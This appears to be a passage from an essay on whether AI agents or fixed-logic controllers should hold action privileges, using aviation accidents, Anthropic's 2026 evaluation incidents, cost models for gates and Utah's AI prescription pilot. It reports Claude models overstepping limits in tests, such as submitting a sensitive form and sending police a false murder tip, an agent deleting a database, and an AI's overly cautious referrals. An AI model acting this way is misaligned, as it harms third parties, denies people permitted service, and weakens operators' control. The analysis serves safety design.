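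The fault was therefore in MCAS's specification and in the authority Boeing gave it, and a bad sensor exposed both. The changes the FAA approved in November 2020 address these problems. The new software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the stabilizer so far that pilots can't overcome it by pulling back. Auto GCAS on the F-16 likewise stops operating when a subsystem it needs has failed.

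### The 1993 landing at Warsaw

MCAS acted when it should not have. On 14 September 1993, fixed logic on an Airbus A320 failed in the opposite way when it blocked an action the pilots needed. The logic was an interlock, a rule that disables a control until some condition holds.

An A320 slows down after landing in three ways. Panels called ground spoilers rise from the wings and press the aircraft onto its wheels, the engines direct thrust forwards, and the wheels brake. Deploying the spoilers or reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The A320 therefore had to establish that it was on the ground:

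- The spoilers required weight on both main landing gear legs, or wheels on both sides turning at more than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust required weight on both legs.

The pilots of Lufthansa flight 2904 expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and with the right wing low. By the time they landed, the wind was behind them. According to the report of Poland's Main Commission for Aircraft Accident Investigation (1994), the right wheels touched the wet runway 770 m from its start, and the left wheels touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then, neither rule's condition for landing was met, so the aircraft covered 755 m, more than a quarter of the 2,800 m runway, without spoilers or reverse thrust. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later because the tyres were sliding on water. The aircraft ran off the end at about 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board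 died.

The interlock's sensors correctly detected no weight on the left leg. The specification was wrong to treat "weight on both legs" as equivalent to "on the ground". The two usually coincide, but not when an aircraft lands on one side first. The interlock also had more authority than its evidence justified, because the pilots, who could see that they were on the runway, could not override it.

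The commission named the crew's decisions in the changing wind as the main cause of the accident, and listed the design features that limited braking among the contributing factors. The accident is therefore better evidence that a false block can contribute to a disaster than that a false block caused this one.

Loosening the rule so that weight on one leg is enough could let a single sensor fault permit reverse thrust in flight. Designers can reduce both risks by using other evidence of a landing, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, but they have to decide which error is worse in each phase of flight. A refusal is harmless for the airline's cancellation because the booking stays as it is, whereas an aircraft halfway along a runway has no safe state to stay in.

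These accidents don't show how often fixed logic fails. Investigators studied them because they were disasters, while interlocks on other aircraft worked on millions of flights that nobody investigated. Waymo's figures include all its miles, so comparing them with these accidents doesn't show that learned control is safer. A learned controller that received only the faulty Lion Air reading could also have pushed the nose down.

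### Anthropic's withdrawal of internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic withdrew live internet access from all internal evaluations of its Claude models. It had previously done so only for some of its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real systems in unintended ways, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. In one, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

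Anthropic found that these cases had minimal effects and considered them much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. It still acted because it hadn't yet confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring could stop such behaviour. This is a sensible way to judge a privilege. The form that Claude submitted did little harm, but Claude could use the same access to reach far more sensitive systems, and Anthropic can't retract what a police department has already received.

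Europa Press quotes Anthropic's explanation that many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible, and that models given impossible tasks sometimes pursue unintended strategies. Live access may therefore be especially risky during evaluations, because testers often set tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

Agents sometimes had that access without anyone having decided to grant it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that models reached the internet in the three incidents Anthropic reported in July because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly. Like PocketOS, the testers didn't know what their agent could reach. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had given a Claude model internet access on purpose. Auditing the environment could have prevented the July incidents but not the institute's, because the audit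 would have found the access that the testers intended. A network block outside the test environment would have stopped both kinds of incident.

Anthropic had also described a narrower safeguard in August, a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier lets harmless web use continue, but it has to recognise the harmful action. Cutting the internet connection doesn't depend on recognising harmful actions, so it protects against ones that nobody anticipated. However, it also blocks every harmless search, and a test without internet access is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave with access in service. Testers can make the test somewhat more realistic by using copies of websites on a closed network, where submitted forms are not sent to anyone outside the test.

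The decision covers evaluations, although Anthropic had also seen unintended actions in ordinary internal use. It is temporary, so Anthropic must decide what evidence would justify restoring access. A period without incidents may be weak evidence. If an agent took a harmful action once in 10,000 runs, it would have about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without one, even if the monitoring didn't work at all. Anthropic could learn more by giving agents impossible tasks, which make harmful actions more likely, on a closed network and counting how many of those actions the monitoring stops.

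## A procedure for assigning each privilege

Anthropic reconsidered one privilege, live internet access, after its models misused it. An operator setting up a new agent has to make many such decisions in advance, one for each credential the agent could reach. A single grade for the whole agent doesn't work, because an agent may be safe with one credential and dangerous with another.

### Earlier work on dividing tasks

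*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed what people did better than machines and what machines did better than people. People were better at improvising, exercising judgment and generalizing from examples. Machines were better at reacting quickly, repeating routine work and deducing results from rules. A language model agent has many of the strengths listed for people, so it complements ordinary code. But the list compares performance, and an operator also needs to know what they can establish about a component beforehand. An agent may handle cancellations better on average than a simple program and still be the wrong component to hold the cancellation privilege.

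*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An action privilege is authority over the last stage, so an agent can do the first three by itself without holding one. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, Claude Code's users went from writing code to approving requests, and they approved nearly all of them.

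Recent scales for AI agents mostly describe how much a person takes part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each step. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

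An action privilege is a matter of agency in this sense, so an autonomy level doesn't determine whether the agent or a controller should hold it. The PocketOS agent couldn't have deleted the database at any level of autonomy if its token had only allowed it to manage web domains. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to describe whole agents and calls for stricter governance at higher ones. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) is closer to what an operator needs because it lets the same agent have different levels for different tasks, depending on the authority each task requires.

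### Six questions

For each privilege, an operator can ask the questions in this table from top to bottom and see which arrangement the answers favour.

| Question | Agent holds the privilege | Agent holds it subject to a gate | Controller holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst outcome, and can anyone reverse it? | Minor, or reversible before it does harm | Serious but limited | Severe and permanent |
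| Can code decide the forbidden cases from trusted records? | No, but little is at stake | Yes | Yes, and it can also choose an acceptable action |
| Is there a safe fallback after a refusal? | Not needed | Yes, because nothing changes or staff take over | No, because something has to keep acting |
| Is there time to check? | Only afterwards | Yes, before the action takes effect | Only for a program that reacts continuously |
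| How costly is a false block? | More than the errors a gate would prevent | Less than those errors | Little, because the controller still does the job |
| How often will the rules or the model change? | The rules change too often to maintain as code | The model changes often, the rules seldom | The rules and equipment seldom change |

Severity comes first because the other questions are unnecessary if the worst outcome is minor. The operator has to consider the worst thing the credential permits, whatever its intended use. Most actions will probably need little further analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A Claude model judged each call separately, so the estimate may have missed cases where several reversible steps added up to permanent harm.

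The second question separates gates from controllers, because a gate needs a rule for what is forbidden and a controller needs a rule for what to do. Code can reject a forbidden cancellation, but it can't write a suitable reply to an upset customer. If the harm is severe and code can't recognise it, none of the three arrangements is adequate, so a person should hold the privilege and the agent should prepare the action for approval.

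The last question affects how long the evidence remains useful. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Evidence about a gate next to the database would still hold after a change of model, which is a reason to prefer gates when the provider updates the model often.

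### When a gate pays for itself

For harms that an operator can express in money, a short calculation shows whether a gate is worth having. Without a gate, harmful actions cost an average of pH per proposal. With one, the operator still pays for those the gate misses, pmH, and also for false blocks and verification. The gate therefore pays when

p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)fB + V/N

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
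|---|---|---|
| p | Share of proposals that are harmful | 0.01 |
| m | Share of harmful proposals the gate misses | 0.1 |
| f | Share of harmless proposals the gate blocks | 0.02 |
| B | Cost of a false block | $5 |
| V | Cost of building and verifying the gate | $20,000 |
| N | Number of proposals the gate will check | 100,000 |
| H | Harm from one harmful action | To be found |

With these invented figures, the left side is 0.009H. False blocks cost 9.9 cents per proposal and verification costs 20 cents, a total of 29.9 cents. The gate pays when H exceeds about $33. Changing one figure at a time moves that threshold a long way:

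| Change | The gate pays when H exceeds |
|---|---|
| Verification costs $1,000 | $12 |
| The gate blocks 20% of harmless proposals | $132 |
| Only 0.1% of proposals are harmful | $333 |
| The gate checks only 1,000 proposals | $2,233 |

If the operator has to verify the gate again whenever the rules change, N is the number of proposals between changes, so a rule that changes weekly may not be worth putting into code.

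A gate can be worthwhile even if most of its rejections are wrong. Out of 10,000 proposals in the original example, 100 are harmful and the gate blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 31% of its rejections are correct. The precision figures in the section on runtime gates alone don't show whether a gate is worthwhile. But staff who see about two wrong rejections for every correct one may start to override every rejection, and the operator would have to include that in m.

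Before granting the privilege, the operator can measure p, m and f by letting the agent propose actions while people carry them out. If 1% of 10,000 proposals are harmful, the trial gives about 100 cases for estimating m. If the gate misses 10 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. The cases have to be this agent's own mistakes, for the reason given in the section on model-based checks.

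A similar comparison helps to choose between a gate and a controller. Here the harm that gets past the gate costs pmH per proposal, which is a thousandth of H, or $2 if H is $2,000. If a controller could do the same job without causing that harm, keeping the gated design would be justified only if the agent's freedom to choose were worth more than $2 per proposal.

### Why the test fails for catastrophes

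Suppose losing its data would cost a company $50 million, and the gate costs 30 cents per proposal. The gate is worth its cost if p exceeds about 7 in a billion. The company would need about 450 million trials without a harmful proposal to show that p is lower than that, by the rule of three, so it can't realistically use testing to justify leaving the gate out.

The test also can't show that the gate is enough. After 3,000 clean trials, p could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the gate misses a tenth of harmful proposals, the expected loss could be from $0 to $5,000 per proposal. Using Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, a simple, verified gate with a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault would lower the maximum to $500, which is still far too much for a routine action. Expected loss is also a poor guide for a company that one such loss would bankrupt, because the company wouldn't survive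 to benefit from the thousands of harmless actions.

The operator should therefore limit H directly by capping the agent's authority. If a credential can reach only one customer's records, the agent can't delete everyone's, however often it makes mistakes. The operator bases the cap on the largest loss it could survive, which it can estimate much better than p. If no cap is tolerable, the agent shouldn't hold the privilege.

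Companies often give employees more authority than they expect them to use. Shajari points out that professional duties, supervision and the fear of losing a job restrain employees in ways that don't carry over to software. An agent therefore needs explicit limits where a company might rely on an employee's discretion.

### Narrower privileges

A cap often lets an operator keep most of an agent's usefulness. It can also lower H enough that a more elaborate gate isn't worth its cost. In the example above, an agent that could do at most $20 of harm per action wouldn't need the $20,000 gate, although simple code would still have to enforce the limit.

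A spending limit needs a running total that all the agents share, as the section on runtime gates showed. The worst loss is then the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody checks. If the airline's agents can issue $500 of vouchers a day in total and staff review the records weekly, the airline can lose at most $3,500.

Delayed execution gives people time to stop a mistake, but only if someone checks the pending action before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday evening ends before Monday morning, so a company without weekend staff needs an alert that reaches someone at home. The delay must also be short enough that the action is still useful. Ten minutes may be fine for an email about next month's trip but too long for one about a gate change at the airport.

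In reversible deletion, the agent's command only hides the data, and a separate program erases it after, say, 30 days. The agent must not be able to shorten that period, run the erasing program or delete the backups. This requires extra storage. If customers have a legal right to have their data erased, the waiting period must end before the legal deadline.

An operator can also limit how long an agent acts before somebody reviews its work. Bensalem and colleagues describe an envelope that sets the agent's autonomy level, its permitted tools and the longest it may run before a checkpoint. The system tightens the envelope when conditions get worse. For example, a maintenance agent might normally work for an hour between checkpoints but be limited to five minutes once a sensor fails.

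### Four assignments

A gate suits booking cancellations. A wrongly cancelled trip may cost a passenger several hundred dollars, well above the illustrative threshold, and the airline can test the six-condition rule for much less than $20,000. Refusing a cancellation is safe, and staff can handle claims of illness, the one condition that code can't check. The gate should also require the customer to confirm by pressing a button, because eligibility doesn't show that the customer wants to cancel. If customers nearly always cancel through the website, a program can hold the privilege and the agent only needs to explain the options.

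Deleting databases should be treated as two privileges, one for test databases and one for production databases. The agent can hold the first if its credential gives access to nothing else. A deterministic program should hold the second, because a wrong deletion could end the company and no rule can establish from the records alone whether somebody still wants the data. The agent may request a reversible deletion. The program then alerts the owner and erases nothing until a waiting period has ended and a named person has approved. If the program wrongly blocks a deletion, the unwanted data only takes up some storage.

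Sending an email is irreversible, and code can't decide whether the text is misleading. But one bad email to one customer usually does limited harm, so the agent can hold a narrow version of the privilege. Code would let it write only to the address on the booking, one customer at a time, up to an hourly limit and after a short delay. A model could check each draft and pass doubtful ones to staff. Suppose that 2% of drafts are misleading and the model misses half of them. Suppose also that it wrongly holds back 5% of the good drafts, at $2 each, and that measuring its performance costs $5,000 per 100,000 emails. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, the check would save money if a misleading email cost more than about $15. Emailing every customer at once should be a separate privilege that requires a person's approval.

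A controller should hold the privilege of changing the tank's inflow, because refusing a command doesn't stop the water and ordinary code can keep the level within limits. The agent can still prepare for peaks in demand by suggesting a target level once an hour, which the controller accepts only if it is within a safe range. A simplex architecture is worth adding only if minute-by-minute control by the agent achieves something that hourly targets can't.

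### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing the assignment of a medical privilege on real patients. The state can temporarily waive rules for a trial, and in October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement that lets an AI system from Doctronic authorize prescription renewals. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, that the experiment also includes pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

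The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the prescription label or bottle, and the system matches the name and identifies the drug.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a database of prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor.
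4. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and whether the drug is still working.
5. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the case to a doctor.

The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. It may renew only drugs on a fixed list, which has 192 entries according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Code can enforce all these limits, but it can't decide whether a drug is still right for the patient, and many of the answers in the fourth step depend on the patient's word. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's full health record. Access would let the system check some of those answers, such as recent test results, against a trusted source.

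The agreement transfers the privilege in phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Who holds the privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | The doctor |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The AI, within the agreed limits |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The AI, within the agreed limits |

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer to the objection for the first phase, but not for the other two phases.

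The pilot was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor usually considered the renewal appropriate. The doctors called 31% of the AI's clinical referrals overly cautious. If that share applies to all of the 28% of cases where the AI didn't recommend renewal, it wrongly held back about 9% of all requests. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

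The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The planned phases are too small to rule out rare, serious errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, by the rule of three. Another 1,000 patients without one would lower that limit to about 1 in 400. The second phase may provide less evidence, because Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires a review of every one. Doctronic also says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce false blocks but could let more dangerous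 renewals through, and the earlier reviews would no longer apply to the system in use.

The state could assign the privilege separately for each group of drugs. Its list includes melatonin, a sleep aid, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. An AI could reasonably renew melatonin after modest testing, with code enforcing the agreed limits. A doctor should keep approving each flecainide renewal, because the possible harm is severe and no fixed rule covers all of it.

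Refusal isn't always safe either. The list also includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and a patient who suddenly runs out of it has a higher risk of a stroke. The fallback for such drugs has to be a doctor who answers before the tablets run out. Code can estimate when they will run out from the size and date of the last supply, and put the most urgent patients first in the doctor's queue.
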